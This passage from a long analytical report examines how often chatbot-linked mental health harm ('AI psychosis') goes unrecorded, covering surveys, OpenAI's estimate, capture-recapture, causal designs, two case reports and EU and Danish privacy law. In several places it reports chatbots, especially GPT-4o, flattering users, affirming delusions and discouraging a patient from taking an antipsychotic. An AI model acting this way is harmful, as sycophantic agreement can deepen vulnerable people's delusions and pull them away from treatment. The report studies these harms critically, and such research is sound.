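A smaller survey has a similar problem with its wording. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports 97 responses from early 2026. The society asked whether members had treated cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. But the write-up describes those 31 as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health purposes. A patient who asks ChatGPT for breathing exercises would fit that description but probably not the question, so readers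 can't tell how many of the 31 had seen harm.

### OpenAI's estimate

AI companies can see conversations that users never mention to anyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million at the time, which would make 0.07% about 560,000 people a week. The Danish and Vanderbilt searches found 66 patients between them in more than three years.

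Dividing one number by the other would not give the share of harm that records miss, because OpenAI counted signs of illness rather than harm from ChatGPT. A woman with bipolar disorder who becomes manic and then writes to ChatGPT could be among the 560,000 even if the chatbot calmed her down. OpenAI has the conversation but usually no record of what happened to her afterwards, while her hospital has that record but usually not the conversation.

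The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that it may change materially as its methods improve, and acknowledges in a footnote that false alarms can outnumber real cases. If its system correctly ignored 99.95% of users without signs of psychosis or mania, it would still wrongly flag 5 in every 10,000 of them. If it flagged 7 in every 10,000 users overall, only about 2 would be real cases. The system may be more accurate than that, and it may also miss people, but OpenAI did not publish its precision or recall with the estimate.

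#### Why the Danish figure matches

The Danish share, 38 of 53,974 patients, is also 0.07%, but only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things.

| | OpenAI | Danish search |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Everyone who used ChatGPT that week | Psychiatric patients, whether or not they used a chatbot |
| **Period** | One week | 34 months |
| **What counts** | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | Any harm to mental health that a chatbot may have contributed to |
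| **Evidence** | Conversations | Clinicians' notes |

The two figures no longer match once they are adjusted to be comparable. Counting only Danish patients with delusions, which are closer to what OpenAI looked for, lowers the Danish figure to 0.02%. Extending OpenAI's period from a week to a year would leave its figure at 0.07% if the same users showed signs every week, but raise it to 3.6% if different users did so each week. OpenAI has not published how many weeks a typical user stays in the count, so the yearly figure could be anywhere in that range.

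Bergson and colleagues similarly wrote that their finding of AI psychosis in 0.013% of Vanderbilt patients "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is more than five times as high. If a gap that large counts as agreement, almost any small percentage would probably count too.

### Who is missing from the records

Records most obviously miss people who have no professional care. Kahlon and colleagues describe users who turned to a chatbot because therapy cost too much or was not available. If the chatbot harms them, no therapist will write it down. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that its survey covers only psychologists' dealings with their own patients.

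A chatbot can also lead someone to skip the meeting at which a professional would have noticed the harm. Of the 428 people in the Polish survey who had not told a doctor about their AI use, 235 said an AI had never led them to skip a medical visit by suggesting they did not need one. The other 193 had skipped a visit for this reason, could not remember or would not answer.

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 27.7% of the young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had also asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of those who had not. But most young people had not talked to a doctor, so they still made up about 70% of the chatbot users.

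Relatives and friends described a loss of insight, the ability to recognise that one is ill, in 60.0% of their Human Line accounts, against 22.1% of first-hand accounts. A person who is sure that ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic truth will not report it to a support group as harm, and may see no reason to visit a doctor. If the illness gets bad enough, someone else may take them to hospital, where a relative can tell staff about the chatbot. But isolation was the most common outcome in the accounts, at 56.8%, and a person who has cut off friends and family may have no one to do either.

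Patients in a first episode of psychosis made up 17 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases. They are probably over-represented, because staff question new patients at length. The records may also under-represent women. At Vanderbilt, 34 of the 45 patients with recorded chatbot use were men, including 15 of the 17 whose use was neutral, but in McBain's survey, girls and young women had about twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The two groups differ in age and illness, and men with psychosis may use chatbots more. But the imbalance also appears in notes about neutral use, so greater vulnerability to harm among men can't be the only reason for it. Clinicians may ask men about technology more often, or men may bring it up more.

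Different sources also show different harms. Delusions were the most common harm in the Danish notes and appeared in 55.1% of the Human Line accounts. The American psychologists reported dependency more than twice as often as distorted thinking or delusions. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day may tell a therapist about it, but is unlikely to be admitted to a psychiatric ward for that alone.

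### The iceberg and the missing wave

Psychiatrists disagree about how much harm goes unrecorded. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls the recorded cases the tip of an iceberg. He told Aarhus University that he fears the problem is more common than most people think, since his team could find only cases that clinicians had described. According to PsyPost, clinicians in the Danish services do not routinely ask about technology, so the team found patients who had happened to mention a chatbot.

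John Torous, the Boston psychiatrist who expected a wave of patients that never came, told Harvard that his colleagues generally do not see people arrive at hospital saying AI made them ill. He considers it "very rare" for a chatbot to trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it. He also thinks people now apply the label "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved at all, and that news reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical context.

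The two men are partly talking about different harms. Østergaard includes patients whose existing illness got worse, and those with suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Torous's strongest claim concerns people who were well before they used a chatbot, and he accepts that chatbots more often amplify an existing delusion or become part of it. The Vanderbilt raters' judgments fit both views. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, and in only 3 did it seem to have started the illness. Among members of the Society of Digital Psychiatry, with which Torous is associated, about 62% called the idea of AI psychosis misleading but concerning, and only 8.5% called it overblown.

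Neither psychiatrist has published a formal forecast, but their positions imply different results if a hospital starts asking every patient about chatbots. If Østergaard is right, staff should find several times as many harmed patients as before, including many whose earlier notes never mentioned AI. If Torous is right, staff should find a lot of chatbot use but few patients whose illness it caused, and most apparent cases should have an earlier history of illness or another explanation.

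If Torous is right, the number of first psychotic episodes will also not rise noticeably as chatbot use spreads. This is a weaker test. In a region that normally has 1,000 first episodes a year, the total would vary by chance between about 940 and 1,060 in most years, so 30 extra cases caused by chatbots would go unnoticed. A flat total would rule out an epidemic of new psychosis, but it would not show whether chatbots were making existing patients worse, which is most of what worries Østergaard.

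Many cases can go unrecorded without any one clinic seeing a wave of them. If 1 in 20 Vanderbilt patients had a psychosis diagnosis, as in the earlier illustration, then about 26 in every 10,000 patients with that diagnosis had a recorded case. At that rate, a specialist with 300 such patients would expect fewer than one recorded case over the whole study, which lasted nearly three and a half years. If the notes captured only a tenth of the real cases, the specialist would have had about eight affected patients in that time. That would not look like a wave, and a doctor who didn't ask might notice only one or two of them.

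Østergaard is almost certainly right that some cases go unrecorded, because few people in the surveys had told a clinician about their chatbot use. The surveys cannot show whether unrecorded cases outnumber recorded ones by two to one or fifty to one. Torous's observation makes the highest figures less likely, at least for severe psychosis, because a very large increase in cases would have filled wards even if no one asked about chatbots.

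### Estimating the total from two lists

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists. They took the method, called capture-recapture, from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish.

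Suppose that a hospital search finds 40 people in one city whom chatbots have harmed, and that a local support group knows of 30. Six people are on both lists. The hospital has therefore found 6 of the support group's 30 people, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of everyone harmed in the city, its 40 patients imply a total of

40 ÷ 0.20 = 200.

The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

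(40 × 30) ÷ 6 = 200.

The two lists contain 64 different people (40 + 30 − 6), so the estimate implies that 136 others are on neither.

With an overlap this small, chance and matching errors can change the estimate a lot. If three people had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 400, and if ten had, it would be 120. If two of the six had given the support group a nickname and the researchers had failed to match them across the lists, the overlap would fall to four and the estimate would rise to 300. False cases on either list also distort the estimate, and the low kappa for delusions suggests there would be some.

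The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Lists of people harmed by chatbots probably wouldn't meet this assumption. Suppose the true total is 200, but the hospital's psychiatrists recommend the support group to their patients. Twelve people might then appear on both lists instead of six, and the estimate would fall to 100. If families joined the group mainly because no hospital would help them, the overlap might be only three, and the estimate would be 400. A researcher who had only the counts 40, 30 and 3 could not tell that this estimate was twice the true total.

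Severity makes the lists dependent even if the hospital and the group have no contact, because people with severe harm are more likely to appear on both. In the extreme case, the 200 people in the example all have severe harm, and 800 others have milder harm that they never mention to a doctor or a support group. Both lists would be the same as they would be without those 800 people, so the estimate would still be 200 when the real total was 1,000. A third list, perhaps from a crisis line, would let researchers check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than they would if they were independent. It would not help them count people who had no chance of appearing on any of the three.

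The existing lists can't be used this way. The Human Line Project removed identifying details before it shared its accounts, so nobody at King's College London can check whether any of the people who wrote them were also hospital patients. The accounts also come from all over the world, with only 26 from Europe, so probably none of them concerns one of the 38 patients in central Denmark. With no overlap, the formula gives no answer.

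## Whether records can show that AI caused the harm

A psychiatric note can show that a clinician connected a patient's decline with a chatbot, but not whether the clinician was right. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard acknowledged this about their own 38 Danish cases, since nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. In the invented case, the man who thought his neighbours were tracking him grew more certain after ChatGPT agreed with him, but he might have grown just as certain if he had spent the week alone in his flat.

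To estimate what would have happened without the chatbot, researchers need data on similar people who didn't use one, or on the same person at times when they didn't. Vanderbilt's two comparison groups don't allow this. Comparing them with the AI psychosis group can show how the patients differed, but it can't test the raters' judgement that a chatbot had made the symptoms worse, because the raters used that judgement to decide who belonged in the group.

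### Other explanations

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom and don't cause the mania. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, by López González, reports that Sarma thinks heavy chatbot use could be a symptom in the same way. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, avoid friends and have urgent questions, all of which could lead to longer conversations with ChatGPT. By the time a clinician meets the patient, both the illness and the heavy use have been going on for weeks.

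Even if the illness came first, the chatbot may still have done harm. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it plausible that early symptoms drive people to use chatbots heavily, which then makes the symptoms worse. Sarma suggests that a chatbot might bring on illness sooner, or make it more severe, in some people who would have fallen ill anyway. To detect this, a researcher would need to know when the symptoms and the heavy use each began.

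#### Delusions about new technology

Another possibility is that the patient would have had a delusion anyway and the chatbot only gave it a subject. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* traces delusions about technology back to 1810, when James Tilly Matthews believed that an "air loom" powered by magnetically charged gases was controlling him. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became significantly more common after people adopted radio and television. More recently, at a day programme for psychosis in Los Angeles, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions had delusions involving technology.

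The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use are good evidence that AI has joined this list. Some of them may have used a chatbot without it appearing in their records, but people can also pick up ideas about AI from the news or films. So some patients in the AI psychosis group might have had delusions about AI even if they had never used a chatbot.

A record can mention a chatbot that did nothing to encourage the patient's delusion. This is most likely for the six patients whose delusion was about the chatbot itself, but it could also apply to some of the 11 Danish patients with delusions. The instructions to the people who read the Danish records gave a chatbot being the "object" of a delusion as one example of potential harm, so a reader could have counted a patient who believed that ChatGPT was spying on him, even if it had never encouraged the idea.

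The idea that AI has only replaced older subjects of delusions is a weaker explanation for the 18 Vanderbilt cases in which the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms, because a television can't reply to a viewer's own theory or tell him that he is right. To test how many cases the idea explains, Bergson's team could count delusions about phones, implants and television in the same records. If AI were only replacing older subjects, those delusions should have become rarer as delusions about AI became more common, with no change in the total.

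#### Drugs and lost sleep

A third factor could lead to both the chatbot use and the psychosis. Several nights without sleep can trigger mania in a vulnerable person, and that person may also turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake to talk to. Drugs can have both effects too. Olisaeloka and colleagues advise clinicians to check whether a patient's chatbot use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress.

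A keyword search makes this problem worse because it selects patients by one suspected cause. A researcher who searched for "ChatGPT" and one who searched for "insomnia" might find the same patient and blame different causes.

These explanations can also combine, and patients with quite different illnesses may look alike in a short account. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list four kinds of illness that people may be calling AI psychosis:

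- a psychotic illness in which AI supplies the theme of the delusions
- psychosis that stress related to AI sets off in a vulnerable person
- a strongly held idea that a chatbot reinforces but that falls short of psychosis
- mania or depression with psychotic ideas about AI

They conclude that existing reports aren't enough to reliably tell these apart. Kahlon and colleagues also judge that the evidence so far suggests how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

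### The release of GPT-4o

The main argument from timing is that 24 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases of AI psychosis came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers said this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users.

The rate of recorded cases almost certainly rose after the release. The search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. At a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have come after the release, and the probability of 24 or more doing so would be only about 1 in 800.

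But the number of people using ChatGPT rose too. Suppose, for simplicity, that ChatGPT gained the same number of users every month from its launch, just before the search period began, and that the risk to each user never changed. The total number of cases would then grow with the square of the time since launch. The share that came before GPT-4o would be

(17.4 ÷ 40.5)² ≈ 0.18,

where 17.4 is the number of months before the release and 40.5 is the length of the whole search. That would put about 23 of the 28 cases after the release.

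| Assumption | Cases expected after GPT-4o's release, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Constant number of cases each month | 16 |
| Steady growth in users, same risk per user | 23 |
| Steady growth in users, and GPT-4o doubled the risk per user | 25 |
| **Vanderbilt's actual count** | **24** |

The actual count lies between the counts we would expect if GPT-4o had no effect and if it had doubled the risk. Real growth was less even than these estimates assume, and psychiatric patients in Tennessee may have started using chatbots earlier or later than other people. Still, the 24 cases are only weak evidence for or against GPT-4o having raised the risk.

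Press coverage and clinicians' awareness would also have added cases to the later period. According to *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, several media outlets reported in 2025 on people whose psychotic symptoms seemed to begin or worsen while they were using ChatGPT. Clinicians who read such stories were presumably more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answers. Counting cases before and after a single date doesn't show when the increase began. If most of the 24 cases date from the second half of 2025, this coverage would be a more likely explanation than a model OpenAI had released a year earlier.

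GPT-4o also can't have affected patients who didn't use it. Only 15 of the 28 patients were recorded as using ChatGPT, and few clinicians would know which model a patient was using.

Laboratory tests could show whether GPT-4o was unusually bad for people with psychosis. In one test, clinicians rated replies from three versions of ChatGPT to psychotic and ordinary prompts without knowing which version had written them. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic prompts, and that GPT-5, which came after GPT-4o, did better than the free version. To support the argument from timing, researchers would have to compare GPT-4o with the models people used before May 2024.

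#### What would separate the explanations

The rival explanations predict different patterns in the records if researchers count neutral mentions and mentions of other companies' chatbots, as well as harm linked to ChatGPT.

| If the cause is | Harm linked to ChatGPT | Neutral mentions of ChatGPT | Harm linked to other chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More users** | Rises gradually | Rise gradually | Follows the number of users of those chatbots |
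| **Press coverage and alert clinicians** | Rises mainly from 2025 | Rise less | Rises mainly from 2025 |
| **GPT-4o's sycophancy** | Rises faster than use from May 2024 | Rise only with use | No change in May 2024 |

Bergson's team could start by checking the dates of its 17 patients with neutral use. If about 15 of them also came after May 2024, growth in use and in recording would be enough to explain the pattern. If far fewer did, something specific to harm must have changed. But with so few patients, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference only if 9 or fewer of the 17 came after the release. The comparison would work much better with records from many hospitals.

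### Single cases

Drug-safety reviewers often have to judge whether a medicine harmed a particular patient. They check whether the symptoms began after the patient took it, improved when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient took it again. They also look for other possible causes. If a rash appears after a tablet, clears up without it and returns with the next one, reviewers have good reason to suspect the tablet, even from a single case.

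Østergaard has called for three tracks of research, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The first is case reports of this kind from clinical practice, written with the patients' consent. Two published cases include details of the patient's conversations with ChatGPT.

#### A woman in San Francisco

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis who was treated at UCSF. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" information about him. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging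 and that she was not crazy. Hours later, she was in a psychiatric hospital with the delusion that she could communicate with her dead brother.

Her delusions cleared up in hospital and she went home after seven days. She started using ChatGPT again and talked to it at length. Three months later the delusions about her brother returned, and she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back to hospital for three days.

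At first glance her case meets all three tests, but other things changed at the same times as her chatbot use.

| | Chatbot use | Sleep | Stimulant for ADHD | Antipsychotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First episode** | Heavy | Very little | Taking it | None |
| **Recovery in hospital** | Apparently stopped | Medication to help her sleep, as needed | Stopped | Started |
| **Second episode** | Heavy | Little, because of air travel | Taking it again | Stopped |

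Any one of the factors in the four columns could explain the pattern. Lost sleep arguably fits it best, because she had resumed long conversations with ChatGPT well before the second episode, but the episode began only after she lost sleep again. Stopping the antipsychotic could also have led to a relapse after a delay.

ChatGPT had also automatically moved her from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot was coincidental. But we would also expect this if GPT-4o had helped to form a belief that later returned without help.

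They nevertheless conclude from her chat logs that ChatGPT played a part in forming her delusions the first time, rather than merely featuring in them as a television might. The logs support the narrower claim that she herself suggested her brother might have left a digital self, and the chatbot then gave her reasons to believe it. Nobody can tell from the logs whether she would have become psychotic that night anyway, after so little sleep and with a stimulant in her system.

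#### A man in London

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o, which told him that his brain was "finally unboxed". He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

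In this case, the timing is evidence against the chatbot being the cause, because the conversation his doctors read began after he had taken the drugs. They thought the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He improved in hospital after staff restricted his use of ChatGPT, but he was also taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and sleeping normally again. He later cut down on chatbots and gave up psychedelics, so his recovery doesn't show which change helped.

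The evidence better supports a smaller claim, that ChatGPT influenced his treatment. The transcript shows that ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine, and when he refused the drug in the emergency department, he cited advice from a chatbot. But he refused olanzapine again during a later hospital stay, after his care plan had restricted his use of ChatGPT, so he may have had other reasons.

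After he recovered, the man gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is a crude version of the comparison researchers need. A proper test would involve many trials of each model, each starting from the whole conversation up to that point, because a model may answer a question more cautiously in isolation than after days of flattery. The test would show what another model would have told him, but not whether he would have followed that advice.

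Drugs complicate other cases as well. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports a patient who had AI psychosis and substance-induced psychosis together. Case reports can show how a chatbot might do harm. A run of patients who relapsed only when they returned to a chatbot would be strong evidence that chatbots were the cause, but only if at least some of them had slept normally, taken no drugs and stayed on the same medication throughout.

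### Stronger designs

#### Matched comparison patients

In a matched study, researchers pair each patient who used a chatbot with a similar patient who didn't, perhaps one with the same age, sex, diagnosis and month of treatment. They then compare how many in each group relapse. If the groups are alike in every other important way, a difference in relapses is probably due to the chatbot.

The difficulty with ordinary records is finding patients who didn't use one. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, half of whom use chatbots, and that chatbots have no effect at all. One patient in ten relapses, including 50 of the 500 users. Staff interview relapsed patients at length and record chatbot use for 20 of those 50. They record it for only 45 of the 450 users who stay well. The records then show the following:

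| | Patients | Relapsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot use recorded** | 65 | 20 | 31% |
| **No chatbot use recorded** | 935 | 80 | 9% |

Chatbots appear to more than triple the risk of relapse, even though they had no effect. Matching the patients by age or diagnosis would not remove this error. To avoid it, staff would have to ask every patient about chatbots, sleep and drugs at the same time, before anyone knew who would relapse.

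They would also need to ask how patients use chatbots, since an occasional question about recipes is unlikely to have the same effect as a nightly conversation about a dead brother. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire that could help. According to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, it adapts the warning signs psychiatrists use for gambling and internet gaming. It also covers whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot, whether they prefer it to family and friends, and how often they believe it over a human expert.

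#### Comparing a person with themselves

A self-controlled study compares periods when a person was using a chatbot heavily with periods when the same person wasn't. Genes, family history and long-standing personality are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference.

Suppose researchers follow 100 patients for 50 weeks. Each patient uses a chatbot heavily in 10 of those weeks and relapses once. If heavy use had no effect, about 20 of the 100 relapses should fall in the heavy weeks. If 40 do, the relapse rate in those weeks is

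(40 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (60 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 2.7

times the rate in the others, because the patients spent 1,000 weeks in total using chatbots heavily and 4,000 weeks not doing so.

This method still can't separate a cause from an early symptom. A study of Sarma's patient would find more mania in weeks with more showers. Researchers could leave out the weeks just before each relapse, when early symptoms might be causing the AI use, but psychosis can develop over months, so this may not be enough. Lost sleep and drug use also vary from week to week, so they would need dates for those too. Clinical notes rarely give such dates, and patients may not remember them.

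#### Time series around model releases

A company's decision to release a new model doesn't depend on whether a particular patient is becoming ill, so a release is a useful point of comparison. Researchers can model the trend in recorded harm before the release and check whether later numbers depart from it. Gradual growth in users would not easily explain a sudden change.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and this change may be a better test than GPT-4o's release. Many people changed models without choosing to, as the woman in San Francisco did, so ChatGPT's users were largely the same just before and after the change. If GPT-4o's sycophancy had been causing much of the harm, recorded cases should have fallen relative to use in the following months. The fall might be gradual, since people who had already developed a delusion would not recover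 as soon as the model changed.

A single hospital has too few cases to show whether harm rose after a model's release. Suppose a hospital records an average of one case a month until a new model doubles the rate. It would average 6 cases in the six months before the release and 12 in the six months after. But even if the model had no effect, 12 or more of those 18 cases would fall in the later period about one time in eight. Ten such hospitals together would average 60 cases before and 120 after, a difference that chance would almost never produce. They would all need to use the same definition of a case and keep recording cases in the same way throughout.

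#### Control terms

Researchers can check for changes in recording habits by searching the same notes for another technology. "YouTube" is a reasonable choice because people had used it for years before ChatGPT. If notes about harm from YouTube double while notes about harm from chatbots quadruple, staff are probably writing more about technology in general. That would explain one doubling of the chatbot notes but not the second.

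The correction will be too small if a news story about AI psychosis prompts nurses to ask only about ChatGPT, because the number of notes mentioning YouTube won't change. It will be too large if YouTube itself becomes more harmful or more popular. Neutral mentions of chatbots are a useful second control because attention to AI in particular should raise them too.

#### Trials of using chatbots less

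Doctors could not ethically expose patients to a chatbot to see whether it made them psychotic, but they could test whether using chatbots less helps. Pierre and colleagues suggest studying preventive measures such as "digital detoxes". A hospital could recruit willing patients who use chatbots heavily, help a randomly chosen half to cut down, and use its ordinary records to compare relapses in the two halves. Random selection should roughly balance differences in sleep, drugs and severity of illness between the halves.

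If 20% of patients normally relapsed within a year and cutting down lowered this to 15%, such a trial would need about 900 patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A negative result would also be ambiguous if the patients who had agreed to cut down carried on as before.

### Linking records to chat logs

The most direct way to fill the gaps in clinical notes is to read them alongside the patients' conversations with AI. UCSF (2026) announced in January that its psychiatrists would do this with researchers at Stanford University. UCSF Magazine reported that by the autumn the team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their chat logs, which it will compare with what it knows of their mental health. The team has not yet published any results.

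Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. But this reinforcement doesn't establish that the users' illness got worse. With both chat logs and treatment records, researchers could check whether patients whose chatbots agreed with them relapsed sooner than patients whose chatbots expressed doubt.

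Logs with dates and times could also help to separate the rival explanations:

| Explanation | What the logs and records would tend to show |
|---|---|
| Illness drives heavy use | Symptoms appear before use increases |
| The delusion takes up current technology | The patient brings a complete belief to the chatbot, which adds little |
| Lost sleep or drugs drive both | Sleepless nights or drug use come before both the heavy use and the symptoms |
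| The chatbot makes the illness worse | Beliefs become firmer after the chatbot agrees, and less so after it expresses doubt |

Message times are useful evidence about sleep. Someone who wrote to ChatGPT at two, three and five in the morning was probably not sleeping much, whether or not a nurse recorded it. Gaps between messages are harder to interpret, since a person can lie awake without using a phone.

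Logs can also reveal harm that no single reply would suggest. Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient who worries about her health and gives ChatGPT the same prompt about her symptoms 20 times a day. Each answer is suitably reassuring, but the repetition could be making her anxiety worse. A clinician might record only that she looks up her symptoms online.

The UCSF team is also looking for markers in the logs that could predict a mental health crisis. Finding good markers would not settle whether chatbots do harm, because a marker can predict a crisis without causing it. For example, if patients write longer messages in the week before a manic episode, a company could use this to offer help sooner, even if its chatbot did not contribute to the mania.

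The results will also depend on who sends in their logs. A patient who thinks ChatGPT is taking over her phone may not want to export her conversations with it, and others may delete the ones that embarrass them. The doctors in the London case had the transcript of one conversation and could not rule out that the man had asked for flattery in another. A study that collects every conversation from each participant, along with the dates of any deletions, would be far more informative than one that collects only those patients choose to share.

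## Privacy law and who may search the records

Patients who send their chat logs to the UCSF team have agreed to take part, but Danish law allowed researchers to search the psychiatric notes of 53,974 patients without their consent. Other countries also allow this but differ on who must approve a search, who may read the notes and how much the researchers may publish.

### Permission in Denmark

The Central Denmark Region's legal office approved the study and waived the requirement for patients' consent under section 46(2) of the Danish Health Care Act. No ethics board had to approve it, because Denmark exempts studies based only on health records.

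The Danish health ministry's bill *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet, 2025) describes section 46(2) of the Health Act, which lets a region approve the release of patient records for a specific research project of substantial interest to society. The region sets the conditions and has 35 days to decide on a complete application. Its approval can cover local councils' patient records as well as hospitals', but it doesn't oblige whoever holds the records to release them.

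*Bekendtgørelse om videregivelse af oplysninger om enkeltpersoners helbredsforhold*, a 2020 order published by Retsinformation, the Danish legal database, normally requires record holders to replace patients' names with codes before releasing records. They can't release records if they have told patients they won't. When the study ends, the researchers must delete, anonymise or return the data, or transfer it to an archive. If they delete it, nobody can later reread the exact data they used.

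The Act also limits what researchers can do with a case they find. They may use the information only for research or statistics, so they could not pass a note from the records to a family that was suing OpenAI. They may contact a patient only with permission from the clinicians who treated that patient, or from the hospital's management if those clinicians can't be reached. The best check on the 38 Danish cases would be to ask the patients for their chat logs, which would require this permission for each patient.

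Danish regions have been less sure about approving searches of notes that clinicians have not yet written. In *Svar på henvendelse vedrørende fortolkning af sundhedslovens § 46* (2022), the health ministry, Sundhedsministeriet, told one region that consent was the starting point and that earlier approvals for future notes, such as those for COVID-19 research, had been a narrow exception. In a later answer, published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the ministry said that section 46(2) doesn't itself rule out such notes. According to another answer from Folketinget, the regions set their own practice. One region could therefore approve a monthly search while its neighbour required a new application each time.

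### Permission in London

Researchers at the South London and Maudsley trust search notes from which names and other identifying details have been removed. The notes stay behind a health service firewall. According to Sedgwick and colleagues, a patient-led committee oversees the system, and a local committee reviews each application. Only the trust's employees, including people with honorary contracts, can get access. An outside critic with an honorary contract and an approved project could in principle reread the notes behind a published result.

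Patients also advise on the software. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *CIS Advisory Group* describes a panel of patients and carers that has met every two months since January 2024 to comment on projects that use natural language processing. The trust trains the members and pays them for their time. The panel can't refuse a project. Its members volunteered, some because they were interested in technology, so they may be more comfortable than most patients with software that searches records.

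### European Union law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits using identifiable health data, with several exceptions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft from the EU's data protection authorities, explains the two that matter most for research on patient records. Either the patient gives explicit consent, or an EU or national law authorises the research and protects patients' rights. Section 46(2) is one such national law. In a country without one, a hospital might have to ask every patient for consent.

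The GDPR makes research easier in other ways. It presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which a hospital first collected the data, so a hospital doesn't have to show that searching old notes for mentions of chatbots is compatible with treating patients. Researchers may not have to inform each patient if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Patients can object, but the hospital may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

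Article 89 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires "appropriate safeguards" for research. The European Data Protection Board interprets this to mean that researchers should use anonymous data if it is good enough for their purpose, coded data if it isn't, and directly identifying data only when strictly necessary.

An AI company could ask to study hospital notes, just as an independent researcher could. Under the EDPB's draft, commercial research can qualify if it is genuinely scientific. The same rules don't require the company to show the hospital its users' conversations.

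The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on amending it. The position keeps the current definition of personal data but clarifies the rules on coded data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiators also have to settle a legal definition of scientific research. The *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* by Science Europe, an association of research organisations, asks them to include studies that repeat earlier work in that definition, which would help anyone who wanted to repeat the Danish search in another country.

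#### The European Health Data Space

From March 2029, a second EU law will give researchers a common route to health records. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and then work inside a secure computer system. They can't download personal data from it or try to identify anyone. A team that wanted to use a language model on the notes in these records would presumably have to run it inside that system instead of sending the notes to a chatbot company.

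The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation requires hospitals to make data from electronic health records available. It also covers data from wellness apps, so the maker of a chatbot sold as a wellness app might have to share data too. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT probably would not count as a wellness app.

Patients will be able to opt out of having their data reused, and this could distort a search for delusions. Suppose that 5% of all patients opt out, but 25% of those with paranoid delusions do, since someone who thinks his neighbours are tracking him has more reason than most to refuse. If a search would have found 40 people whose paranoia a chatbot had worsened, it would now find 30. The number of patients in the search would fall by only 5%, so the harm would look about a fifth rarer than it was.

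In a 2024 document on the draft law, the Council of the EU noted that countries could make exceptions to the opt-out for research that public bodies do for important reasons of public interest. Such an exception would make the count more complete by including people who had opted out.

### United States law

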